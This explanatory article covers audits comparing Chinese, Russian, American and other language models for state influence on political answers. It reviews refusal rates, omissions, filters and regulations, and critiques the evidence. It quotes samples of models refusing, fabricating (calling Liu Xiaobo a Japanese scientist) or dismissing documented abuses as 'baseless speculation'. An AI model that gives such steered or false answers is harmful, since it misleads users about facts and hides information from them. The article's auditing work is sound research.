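# Comparing language models from different countries to detect state influence on their answers

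## How states can shape a model's answers, and what a comparison can reveal

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Companies in the United States, China, Russia and elsewhere build them under different laws, and the models often answer the same political question differently. Researchers ask models from several countries the same questions and compare the answers for signs that a government has influenced some of them. This method is cheap and needs no access to a developer's files, but it is much less clear how well it can show why two answers differ.

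Liu Xiaobo won the Nobel Peace Prize and went to prison for calling for an end to single-party rule in China. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote a Chinese model that described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. If a model from another country gave the correct biography, the comparison would show that at least one of them was wrong, and anyone could look up which. It would be harder to establish why the model was wrong. The Chinese government suppresses information about dissidents, so censorship is an obvious possible cause. But models often fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions, so a model that had met Liu's name only a few times in its training text might give the same answer. Pan and Xu count such answers as a sign of censorship because they keep correct information from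 the user, but acknowledge in a note that sparse knowledge can produce them too.

A state-induced distortion is a refusal, omission, falsehood or slant that traces back to a government's rules, pressure or control of the media. It is deliberate steering if a developer or host built it in on purpose, but it can also enter a model through the training text without anyone at the company noticing. Ordinary error has no political aim and comes from chance, missing knowledge or weak ability. The model under audit is the target model. The other models that answer the same questions form the baseline panel, which may itself be wrong.

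### Where a state can act on a model

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. Most of what a model can tell a user about Liu Xiaobo comes from this stage. In post-training, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples and ratings, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Then a host, which may be the developer or another company, runs the model for users. Hosts often add a system prompt, which is a hidden instruction at the start of each conversation, and filters that block some questions or answers.

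A state can affect pretraining without contacting the developer. Decades of deletion leave gaps in the text that a country produces. Pan and Xu point out that material about protests and other collective action is largely missing from Chinese digital text. State media fill some of the remaining space, and their articles also reach the training data of models from other countries. An American developer who collects Chinese web pages gets text with the same gaps. A state can also pressure a company over its choice of sources. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, ran a campaign against "abuse of AI technology". In a public account of the results, which Pan and Xu quote, the regulator reported that the company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and had written strict standards for its web crawling.

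Legal duties affect a model's answers mainly during post-training, when developers turn a rule about forbidden content into a guideline for the people who rate answers, or into example replies for the model to imitate. The resulting behavior is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so every copy of the weights includes it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run.

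Services run filters outside the model. In its account of the 2025 campaign, the regulator also credits the companies 360 and DeepInsight with blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that services censored single replies, whole conversations and user accounts. After some prompts, Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot suggested changing the subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history. A researcher who queries the model through a programming interface, as Pan and Xu did for their main results, may miss these measures.

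The same model can therefore answer differently depending on who runs it. CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, tested four Chinese models through a service called OpenRouter for its paper *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). The same prompt did not always produce the same output through another route, and the paper limits its findings to OpenRouter.

### China's Interim Measures

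China has the best-documented legal duty of this kind. Seven government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the rules took effect on August 15. AGORA's English text (2023) is an unofficial translation.

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, undermines national unity and social stability, or harms the nation's image. The same list includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information, which many governments restrict in some form. But the ban on harming the nation's image can also cover true statements. Article 4 also calls for accurate and reliable output, and Article 7 for true, objective and diverse training data. The Measures give no rule for cases in which an accurate answer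 harms the nation's image.

Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The April 2023 draft would have required all providers of generative AI to apply for an assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). In its notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration counted 1,245 services that had completed filing by October 31, 2026, compared with the 611 that CEIAS reported for November 2025. Another 955 applications and functions that use an already filed model had completed a lighter registration with local offices. These products must display the model's name and number, so an auditor can tell which model each one uses.

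Other articles regulate how models are built. Article 8 requires developers to write clear rules for data labellers and train them in legal compliance. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. Article 19 lets inspectors demand an explanation of data sources, labelling rules and algorithms, and Article 21 allows penalties up to suspension of the service and criminal prosecution. A separate technical standard sets test questions and pass marks.

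Pan and Xu describe this as delegated enforcement. Officials hold the company responsible and leave it to work out which answers will get it into trouble, so it has good reason to block too much. It may even block answers that officials are very unlikely to object to. DeepSeek's model refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions near it praise Mao Zedong.

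The Measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. This scope is narrower than Pan and Xu suggest when they write that the Measures require government approval of all models from China before release. The text does not oblige a company to steer the English answers of a model that it offers only abroad. If such a model repeats official positions anyway, one plausible reason is that the company finds it cheaper to train one model for everybody than to train two. The Measures would then be a cause of the distortion even though they do not require it.

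### Influence by other states

Russia has also adopted a values requirement. A law its parliament passed on July 8, 2026 creates two categories of large model, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). A "sovereign" model must be developed and fully controlled by a Russian company, while a "national" one may contain foreign open-source components. Both must comply with Russian law and with the country's traditional moral and spiritual values. President Putin has signed the law, according to Goncharuk's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026), published in the government's newspaper on July 26.

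The law's requirements for the two categories apply only from March 1, 2027, and existing systems have until September 2032 if their data stay in Russia. According to the parliament's notice, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), the speaker of the lower house, Vyacheslav Volodin, called it a framework law for which the government must now prepare detailed rules. So this law cannot explain a slant that auditors measured in Russian models in 2025 or 2026, unless developers adapted to it early. Older laws, owners with ties to the state and the condition of Russian media remain possible explanations.

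In the United States, the pressure comes through consumer protection law. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on AI. Under it, a company that bends its system's answers toward an ideological goal without telling users may be breaking the law against deceiving consumers. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers might break federal law, as might complying with a Colorado law against AI-driven discrimination. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

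A proposed reading of consumer law is much less restrictive than a filing system with a list of forbidden political content, but it gives American developers a reason to adjust political answers to suit an administration. American models often serve as the standard of comparison, and Pan and Xu's baseline panel consists entirely of them. A comparison with such a panel measures how far the target departs from models whose developers also have reason to consider their government's preferences.

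### Rival explanations of a disagreement

Suppose again that one model answers a question about Liu Xiaobo correctly and the other does not. The difference may be due to chance, because models choose their words partly at random and a second attempt might be correct. The model that got it wrong may also lack the knowledge. Its training text may differ from the other model's, either for political reasons or for innocent ones such as the humour and indirectness of Chinese social media. Some developers train their models to avoid contentious topics, whatever the country. Others may be following their customers, whose preferences may differ from those of customers elsewhere. A developer or host may also have steered the answer deliberately.

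A single answer isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but a pattern across many answers sometimes is, because each explanation predicts different results when the auditor changes the topic, the language or the host. The table shows what to expect from each one acting alone.

| Explanation | Topics | Languages | Hosts of the same weights | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
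| Chance | Any; changes from one run to the next | No stable pattern | No stable pattern | None; evens out over repeated runs |
| Lack of knowledge | Obscure matters, political or not | Worse where the model had little training text | Same everywhere | Scattered |
| Training data | Matters on which the available text is thin or one-sided | Strongest in the language of that text | Same everywhere | Toward whatever the text favours; gaps where text is missing |
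| General caution | Contentious matters in every country | Similar, apart from uneven safety training | Mostly the same; a system prompt can add to it | Refusals and hedging on all sides |
| Market preference | Whatever home customers like or dislike | Strongest in the home language | Strongest on the developer's home service | Toward customers' tastes, which may match the official line |
| Deliberate steering in post-training | A bounded set that follows official concerns | Present in several, perhaps weaker outside the home language | Survives a change of host | Toward the official line, or silence |
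| Deliberate steering by a filter | The same set, plus harmless questions that share its keywords | Depends on the languages that the filter covers | Disappears with the filter | Blocked or deleted answers |

In practice, several of these act together, and some rows are hard to tell apart. Market preference is the hardest to distinguish. A company that avoids politics because its business customers dislike controversy might give much the same answers as one that obeys a regulator. Questions that matter to the regulator but hardly at all to customers help separate the two. For example, few chatbot buyers can have a commercial reason to prefer a wrong answer about a little-known jailed journalist.

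If a model repeats an official claim because official claims dominated its training data, the state has caused the distortion even though nobody at the company steered the model. An auditor can perhaps accuse a government without knowing whether the developer steered the model, but needs to know this before accusing the developer.

### Why errors that lean one way matter

A model that merely lacks information about Chinese politics should get flattering facts wrong about as often as embarrassing ones, and it should do badly on Bolivian politics too. If a state has steered the model's answers, the errors should tend to favour the state and cluster on the topics the state cares about.

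In an invented example, an auditor finds 20 wrong answers about a government, and 17 of them make it look better than the facts do. If each error were equally likely to help or harm the government, 17 or more out of 20 would help it in only about one in 780 audits, so chance is a poor explanation. But this calculation assumes that the 20 errors are independent. If ten of them repeat one false claim from a widely copied article, the auditor has far fewer than 20 pieces of evidence. The calculation also assumes that errors would otherwise split evenly, which would be false for a model that is polite about every government, even if no state had steered it. The auditor can check for this by making the same count for other governments.

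The content of an error can be more informative than the number of errors. CEIAS asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, how Australia views the current international order. The reply began with Australia, turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party in its second sentence, and used Xi Jinping's slogan "a community with a shared future for mankind". Ignorance about Australia does not explain the slogan, so the model must have learned it in training. The reply alone is not enough to determine whether it came from a large volume of official text or from a post-training team trying to meet a filing requirement.

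Ordinary errors can also lean in one direction. Models repeat popular misconceptions, and different models repeat the same ones because they are trained on much the same web pages. A lean is a reason to look for steering, but the auditor still has to rule out innocent causes.

### Difference-in-differences

Refusals have no direction, so an auditor needs another way to separate a model that avoids certain topics from one that refuses a great deal in general. The usual tool comes from economics. It uses two sets of questions: sensitive ones, on which the auditor suspects state influence, and control ones, on which there should be none. Difference-in-differences is the gap between two groups of models on the sensitive questions minus their gap on the control questions:

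D = (T_s − B_s) − (T_c − B_c)

Here T is the target model's refusal rate, B is the baseline panel's, and s and c stand for sensitive and control questions. In an invented example, the target refuses 40% of sensitive questions and 5% of control questions, while the panel refuses 3% and 2%, respectively. The gaps are 37 and 3 points, so D is 34 percentage points. Rates of false or slanted answers can replace refusal rates.

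The subtraction removes anything that raises the target's refusals by the same amount on both sets. A general tendency to refuse, an unreliable connection or a scoring program that counts polite phrases as refusals would raise the 40% and the 5% equally and cancel out. Any difficulty in the sensitive questions that affects all models equally would also cancel out. Pan and Xu use the same logic without the formula when they compare their full list of questions with 30 less sensitive ones.

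D can be misleading if general caution multiplies refusal rates instead of adding the same amount to each. Suppose, in another invented case, that the target refuses 40% of sensitive questions and 20% of control questions, while the panel refuses 4% and 2%. D is 18 points, even though both refuse sensitive questions twice as often as control questions. A target that is ten times as cautious as the panel on all questions would account for the whole difference. In the first example, the conclusion is much the same whether caution adds or multiplies, because multiplying caution would predict a refusal rate of 7.5% on sensitive questions and the target refuses 40%. An audit should report all four rates so that readers can check this for themselves.

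The estimate of 34 points is also subject to sampling error. With one baseline model, 100 questions in each set and one answer to each question, the 95% margin is roughly 11 points either way. Asking the same questions again reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error that arises if the auditor happened to choose unusual questions.

The control questions can also distort D. If a filter catches harmless questions, such as ones about the Great Wall, the target's control rate rises and D understates the effect. If the control questions are easier or less contentious than the sensitive ones, D may reflect general caution about politics that is unrelated to any particular state. Questions about equally contentious events in other countries are therefore better controls than questions about cooking.

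Even a large and precise D could come from any cause that affects only the target model and only its answers to sensitive questions. Such causes include censored training text, a commercial wish to stay out of domestic politics, and deliberate steering, whether in the weights or in a filter. Attributing D to a state requires assuming that, without the state's influence, the target's two refusal rates would have differed by as much as the panel's do. No comparison of answers can confirm that assumption, because nobody can observe the same model built in the same country under a different government. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their design does not establish a causal link between regulation and censorship.

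## Nine models and 145 questions on Chinese politics

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often, and the gap is much too large to be chance. Pan and Xu argue that government regulation probably explains an important part of the gap, but the evidence for this is considerably weaker than the evidence for the gap itself.

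### Questions, models and repetitions

The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek, from 2025. The American models were Meta's Llama 2, an "uncensored" variant of it, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Of these, only GPT-4o dates from 2025. Developers have since released several newer generations, so the rates below do not describe the models people use in late 2026.

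Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023. Each question asks the model, in Chinese, to "please tell me about" a person, an event, a law or an organisation. They took 14 topics from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media and 74 from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. The other 57 come from Human Rights Watch's reports on China. The first two sources are useful because the government itself picked the topics by censoring them. The Human Rights Watch topics are more mixed and include China's charity law and its law against domestic violence.

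Each model went through 100 conversations, except Ernie Bot, which had fewer. Every conversation contained all 145 questions in a new random order. A full 100 conversations produced 14,500 answers, but these covered only 145 questions, so Pan and Xu rightly use the question as the unit in their statistical analysis. Because the questions share a conversation, a model that has just refused to discuss Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, may be more guarded about the harmless question that comes next. The random order spreads this effect across the questions but does not remove it.

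Pan and Xu also repeated the test for several models at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Changing the temperature made almost no difference. DeepSeek, for example, refused 36.5% of the questions at both settings.

### Refusals

Among the Chinese models, BaiChuan refused 60% of the Chinese-language questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. ChatGLM's rate was closer to those of the American models than to that of any other Chinese model. CEIAS's summary of the study gives the range for the Chinese models as 30% to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM.

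| Model | Date | Refused | Completely inaccurate, share of all replies | Completely inaccurate, share of replies that were not refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8.3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 21–23% | 34–36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | 18% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8.6% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1.3% | not scored | not scored |
| Llama 2 Uncensored | 2023 | 2.8% | not scored | not scored |
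| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 0% | 6–7% | 6–7% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2% | 10–11% | 10–11% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 0–0.1% | 8% | 8% |

To count refusals, Pan and Xu searched the replies for phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I am unable", and applied a limit of 100 characters. This method matched classifications by human readers and language models more than 90% of the time. An error of that size cannot explain the gap between refusal rates of 36% and zero, but it matters more for ChatGLM's rate of 10%.

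The list of phrases also includes "I do not know" and "I do not have", so an honest admission of ignorance can count as a refusal. Some questions are obscure enough that a model may not know the answer, such as one about a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu. On this measure, a model that admits ignorance looks more censored than one that guesses.

Small differences in punctuation or wording can also make a keyword search miss refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) compared how often one model refused prompts about North Koreans and about Americans, and found a ratio of 1.76. Without a correction for curly apostrophes, the search missed 20 refusals that began "I can't", and the ratio fell to 1.15. Chinese has no such apostrophes, but translation can cause a similar problem. Pan and Xu had GPT-4o translate the English replies into Chinese to compare the two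 languages. Human reviewers found no errors in a 5% sample of the translations, but a correct translation can still express a refusal in words that are not on the list.

The length of the replies adds little evidence. BaiChuan's replies were the shortest, averaging 172 characters, but refusals are short. Pan and Xu therefore repeated the comparison without refusals and found that the Chinese models still wrote less on average. Most of that difference comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000 characters per answer. The other four American models averaged about 390 characters and the Chinese models about 360. ChatGLM and DeepSeek both wrote more than either version of Llama 2.

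### Wrong answers

An answer was "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key components of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. Pan and Xu report a rate of such answers of about 22% for DeepSeek, 8.3% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, and 6% to 10% for the American models they scored. (The regression in their supplement puts ChatGLM slightly higher, at 8.6%.) Two of the four Chinese models fall inside the American range, and GPT-4 did worse than both. Refusal rates distinguish the Chinese models from the American ones much better than inaccuracy rates do.

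However, the error rates understate how often models that refuse a lot are wrong when they do answer. BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions and was completely inaccurate on only 8%, so refusals cannot count as inaccurate. They seem to remain in the total, because the analysis includes all 145 questions for every model. If so, BaiChuan made its errors in the 40% of replies that were not refusals, and about 21% of those were completely inaccurate. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for the other models, and only ChatGLM remains within the American range. Kashif and colleagues had the same problem in their audit of bias. When they included refusals in the responses they scored, the results for the group that the model refused more often looked less biased.

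DeepSeek had the highest error rate of all, and its errors are the hardest to attribute to weak ability. It was the most capable of the four Chinese models, and Pan and Xu describe it as matching the best American models of its time.

The scoring was fairly rough, agreeing with human judgments of accuracy 83% of the time. If those judgments were yes-or-no, a program that marked every answer accurate would agree with them 90% of the time on a model with a 10% error rate. The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4o is probably too large for scoring errors to explain, but differences of two or three points between models mean very little.

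Pan and Xu sort the inaccurate answers into three forms. In a **refutation**, the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that there was no official information in China to show that he was one, and added that China is a country ruled by law and that everyone should safeguard social stability. This counts as an error because it contains none of the refusal phrases, though a reader might well call it a deflection. Ignorance could explain the first half of the reply, but the model must have learned the lecture about stability, either from official text or from its post-training. Refutations also appear in later models. Alibaba's Qwen dismissed reports of camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation", according to *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report by Reporters Without Borders.

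An **avoidance** is an answer that leaves out the main point. When asked about internet censorship in China, one model said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" but did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A model trained mostly on Chinese official documents might write this even if its developer did not steer it.

The reply that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist is an example of **fabrication**. The model got him wrong even though the question introduced him as a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. That could suggest deliberate concealment, but a model with almost no information about Liu could also have put his biography together from associations in real text. Japan, nuclear weapons and the Peace Prize do occur together, because Eisaku Satō, a former Japanese prime minister, shared the prize in 1974 after his government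 had signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu give one example of each form but do not count how often each occurs. These counts would be useful because refutations are much harder to explain as ordinary error than fabrications are.

### Chinese questions and English questions

Pan and Xu first argue that if the refusals came from censored or one-sided Chinese text in the training data, the models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. They did, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American groups.

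This rules out the use of Chinese in the questions as the only cause of the gap, but training data could still be the main cause. Much of what a model learns in one language carries over to others, and a developer can filter English pages before training. A model trained on very little text about Tiananmen in any language would do badly in both Chinese and English, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem. Pan and Xu claim only that differences in training cannot explain the whole gap, but even that assumes the effects of training data stay mostly within one language.

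The test covers only three of the Chinese models, because Pan and Xu did not put the English questions to Ernie Bot. The wording also differs between the two languages. "Internet commentators" in the Chinese questions becomes the "50 Cent Party" (a mocking name for people paid to post in support of the government) in the English ones, "the June Fourth incident" becomes the "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre", and "the three years of difficulty" becomes the "Great Chinese Famine". If the blunter English terms cause more refusals, the real language gap is larger than the one Pan and Xu measured.

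Language can matter more for other kinds of distortion. CEIAS found that, on the ten most affected topics, newer Chinese models gave answers with substantial official Chinese framing 24% of the time in English and 59% of the time in Mandarin.

### The 30 less-sensitive questions

The second argument is against market preferences and technical weakness, as well as training data, as explanations for the refusals. Pan and Xu picked out 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive. The Chinese models refused these much less often than the rest, and the difference in refusal rates between them and the American models was much smaller. If the Chinese models refused because they were less capable, or because their makers had different commercial aims, they should have refused the less sensitive questions about as often as the others.

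The contrast is larger than this comparison shows, because the full list of 145 questions includes the 30. If BaiChuan had answered all 30, its overall refusal rate of 60% would mean it refused 76% of the other 115.

This is good evidence against a general habit of refusing, an unreliable connection or a lack of ability. The order of the topics is further evidence. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and rarely on historical events or on Chinese leaders and their policies. The order was similar for the other Chinese models. Xi Jinping is among the 30, and a company that merely wanted to keep its chatbot out of politics would presumably have avoided him too.

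The control does much less to rule out training data as a cause, because of how Pan and Xu chose it. They first used their own judgment, then searched for each topic on Baidu, China's main search engine, which is itself censored, to confirm that information was available. Chinese text on the 30 topics is therefore plentiful. They include Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping and the 1911 Revolution, while the rest of the list includes the founder of a small human rights website. A model whose only problem was a lack of training text on the more obscure topics would also do better on the 30. To separate the two causes, an auditor would need harmless questions about people and events as obscure as the sensitive ones.

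Some commercial explanations also remain possible. Business customers may be happy with a chatbot that discusses Deng Xiaoping but prefer one that stays silent on Tiananmen. A difference-in-differences comparison with the American models cannot rule this out. Those models refused almost nothing in either set, so they do not indicate how a cautious model without government pressure would treat the sensitive questions.

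### A model released before the rules

The third argument comes from ChatGLM. Pan and Xu tested a version released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. It refused 10% of the questions, compared with 32% to 60% for the three Chinese models released afterwards. The American models changed little over the same period.

ChatGLM shows that a Chinese model trained on Chinese text need not refuse a third of these questions. But it is only one model, and it differs from the others in more than its date. Pan and Xu note that it came out of academia, which may explain its lower level of censorship, and they call the pattern suggestive.

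The three later models also differ greatly from one another. BaiChuan's refusal rate was 28 points higher than Ernie Bot's under the same rules, while Ernie Bot's was only 22 points higher than ChatGLM's. So one company's choices can apparently change the rate as much as the law supposedly did. Comparing versions of one company's model from before and after August 2023 would remove much of this problem.

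The period before the Measures was also regulated. Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers media that software generates or alters, took effect on January 10, 2023, according to an editor's note to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that these rules already required companies to file their algorithms with the regulator. The draft of the Measures had also been public since April 2023, so developers could have started to adapt well before August. So the comparison is at best between lighter and heavier regulation, with one model under the lighter regulation.

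Pan and Xu are mostly careful in their conclusions. They concede that a study which only observes existing models cannot show that regulation caused the censorship. But their significance statement describes the differences as "not explained by technological limitations or market preferences", whereas the article concludes only that such factors cannot fully explain them. The article's more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the general reason in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. Models from different countries differ in their regulatory environment, training data and design choices all at once, and a comparison between countries cannot separate their effects.

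### What the programming interface leaves out

Pan and Xu queried the models through programming interfaces, while most people use a website or an app. Ablove and colleagues studied the websites in March 2025. They sent 80 sensitive queries, each in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, to the chat services of Baidu, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, and recorded the traffic between browser and server. They found filters outside the models that blocked the user's question, the model's answer or the results of a web search. Sometimes the service withheld a nearly complete answer that had already reached the user's computer. A test that bypassed the filter would have recorded no refusal in these cases, so Pan and Xu's figures may understate how often the Chinese services withheld answers from users.

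However, an interface can have its own filter. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), a test on company reports, 20 questions put to Kimi K2.6 were refused through its developer's interface, but the model answered all 20 through an intermediary. Three DeepSeek models, used through their developer's interface, refused the same five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Because a refusal rate depends on both the model and how it is accessed, it is unclear how much of DeepSeek's 36% comes from the model's weights and how much from a filter.

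## Fourteen models from the West, China and Russia in six languages

Pan and Xu's comparison covered only Chinese and American models. Adding more countries helps separate a government's influence from other differences, because each country's models and politicians serve as controls for the others. If Chinese models refuse to discuss Chinese politicians, an auditor can check whether Russian and French models also refuse, and whether the Chinese models avoid Russian politicians too. Western models are also tested for state influence, instead of being used only as the standard.

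Researchers at Ghent University in Belgium made such a comparison in two studies. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) counted refusals and omissions. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) measured how favourably models describe people. Both studies use largely the same answers, collected in November and December 2024, so neither independently confirms the other.

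### Hard and soft censorship

Noels and colleagues examined what 14 models wrote about 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists, political scientists and military figures. Seven of the models are American, three Chinese, two Russian, one French and one Israeli. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" and a name, in up to six languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Everyone on the list has a Wikipedia article in all six, which excludes most of the obscure dissidents in Pan and Xu's questions.

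Noels and colleagues call an open refusal "hard censorship" and the omission of important facts from an answer "soft censorship", without implying that anybody intended either. They divide refusals into error messages, canned replies (identical text in response to many different prompts) and generated refusals, which the model words itself. Error messages and canned replies suggest a filter outside the model, while generated refusals probably come from its training. An auditor can therefore get some idea of where a refusal arises without inside access to the system.

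An LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) identified the generated refusals by comparing each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary and labelling it a match, a mismatch or a refusal. Noels and colleagues discarded the mismatches, 8.8% of the 156,486 answers, because they thought a company was unlikely to steer its model to invent things. Their study would therefore have excluded the reply that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist.

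Refusals made up 3.3% of the answers, but the judge made some mistakes. For example, one Gemini answer correctly noted that there are two famous men called Michael Collins, and the judge counted it as a refusal. Such mistakes could account for much of a 1% refusal rate, but they hardly matter for a model that refuses 30% of the time.

### Refusals by country

The table shows how often each model refused, by the person's place of birth. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates for Africa, the rest of Asia, Latin America and other developed countries.

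| Model | Developer's country | Born in China | Born in Russia | Born in the US | Born elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | Russia | 15.8% | 38.1% | 16.0% | 17.4–28.8% |
| YandexGPT | Russia | 21.1% | 30.5% | 13.4% | 16.1–28.2% |
| DeepSeek | China | 5.8% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.4–1.3% |
| Qwen | China | 6.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 2.6–3.7% |
| Wenxiaoyan | China | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 3.6–5.7% |
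| Gemini, default filters | US | 0.9% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 1.9–6.5% |
| Gemini, most filters off | US | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 0.0–0.8% |
| GPT-4o | US | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.0–1.5% |
| Claude | US | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.7–1.1% |
| Grok | US | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | US | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | US | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Mistral | France | 1.5% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8–2.7% |
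| Jamba | Israel | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1–0.3% |

The two Russian models refused far more requests than the other models. GigaChat, from the majority state-owned bank Sberbank, refused 33.5% of requests in Russian and 7.5% in English. YandexGPT, from the technology company Yandex, refused 27% in Russian and less than 15% in English. The names were the same in both languages, and a Russian model should know at least as much in Russian, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the higher refusal rates in Russian. Nearly all of GigaChat's refusals were canned, which suggests a filter that works mainly on Russian text. YandexGPT answered a question about Hunter Biden by saying that many websites have information on the topic and linking to Yandex's search engine. The study counts this deflection as a refusal.

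Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen most often refused requests about people born in China. DeepSeek declined in its own words to discuss Liu Xiaobo. It also returned error messages for 3.2% of the requests about Chinese figures and for almost none of the others, so a filter outside the model apparently targeted requests about Chinese figures. The list contains only 57 people born in China, so DeepSeek's refusal rate of 5.8% amounts to about 20 answers across six languages, and these may concern just a few people.

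Baidu's Wenxiaoyan did not refuse any questions about Chinese-born figures, although Baidu's earlier Ernie Bot refused about a third of Pan and Xu's questions. The two studies used different models and different questions. The Ghent list is a broad sample of well-known people rather than a list of sensitive topics.

Most Western models refused less than 2% of requests in most languages. The exceptions were Mistral, which refused 5.3% in Arabic, and Gemini with its default filters, which refused between 3.4% and 5.7% in every language.

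### Do refusals suit a domestic audience?

Noels and colleagues write in their abstract that censorship is "predominantly tailored to an LLM provider's domestic audience", but their numbers support this for only some of the models. Only the two Russian models clearly refused most in their home language. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most in Arabic, and Wenxiaoyan refused more in English than in Chinese. YandexGPT refused almost as often in Spanish (26%) as in Russian, which tailoring to a domestic audience does not explain. Buyl and colleagues list English and Russian as the only languages YandexGPT supports, so some of the Spanish refusals may be a standard reply to text the service could not handle.

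The two Russian models, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini with default filters refused most often when asked about people from their own country. This pattern is less clear than it looks for the Russian models, because ten of the 12 other models also refused more often for people born in Russia than for people born in the United States, though sometimes by only a tenth of a percentage point. With GPT-4o as the baseline, GigaChat has a large difference-in-differences of 21 percentage points, but the effect disappears if caution multiplies refusal rates instead of adding to them. GigaChat refused 2.4 times as often for Russian-born figures as for American-born ones, YandexGPT 2.3 times, and GPT-4o and Mistral 2.6 times. The ratios for GPT-4o and Mistral are imprecise because they come from very few refusals. The data show clearly that the Russian models avoided politics in general, especially in Russian,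 but are much weaker evidence that they protected Russian politicians in particular.

Place of birth is also a crude way to sort people. It puts Vladimir Putin and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in the same group but leaves out Stalin, who was born in Georgia.

The evidence against DeepSeek is stronger. Claude and Grok also refused most often on Chinese-born figures, but at rates below 2%, and always in the model's own words rather than with error messages. GigaChat refused less often on Chinese figures than on those from any other region, so not every cautious model treats these people as a sensitive subject.

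### Measuring omissions without a reference answer

Writing a correct biography for each of 2,371 people was impractical, so Noels and colleagues used the models' agreement with one another to decide what a description should include. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked every description against three lists: the UN's development goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and crimes under international law. For each item, it recorded whether the text described the person as advancing or harming the goal or right, or as fighting or committing the crime. The researchers counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80% of the models with a valid answer mentioned, such as a general having committed war crimes.

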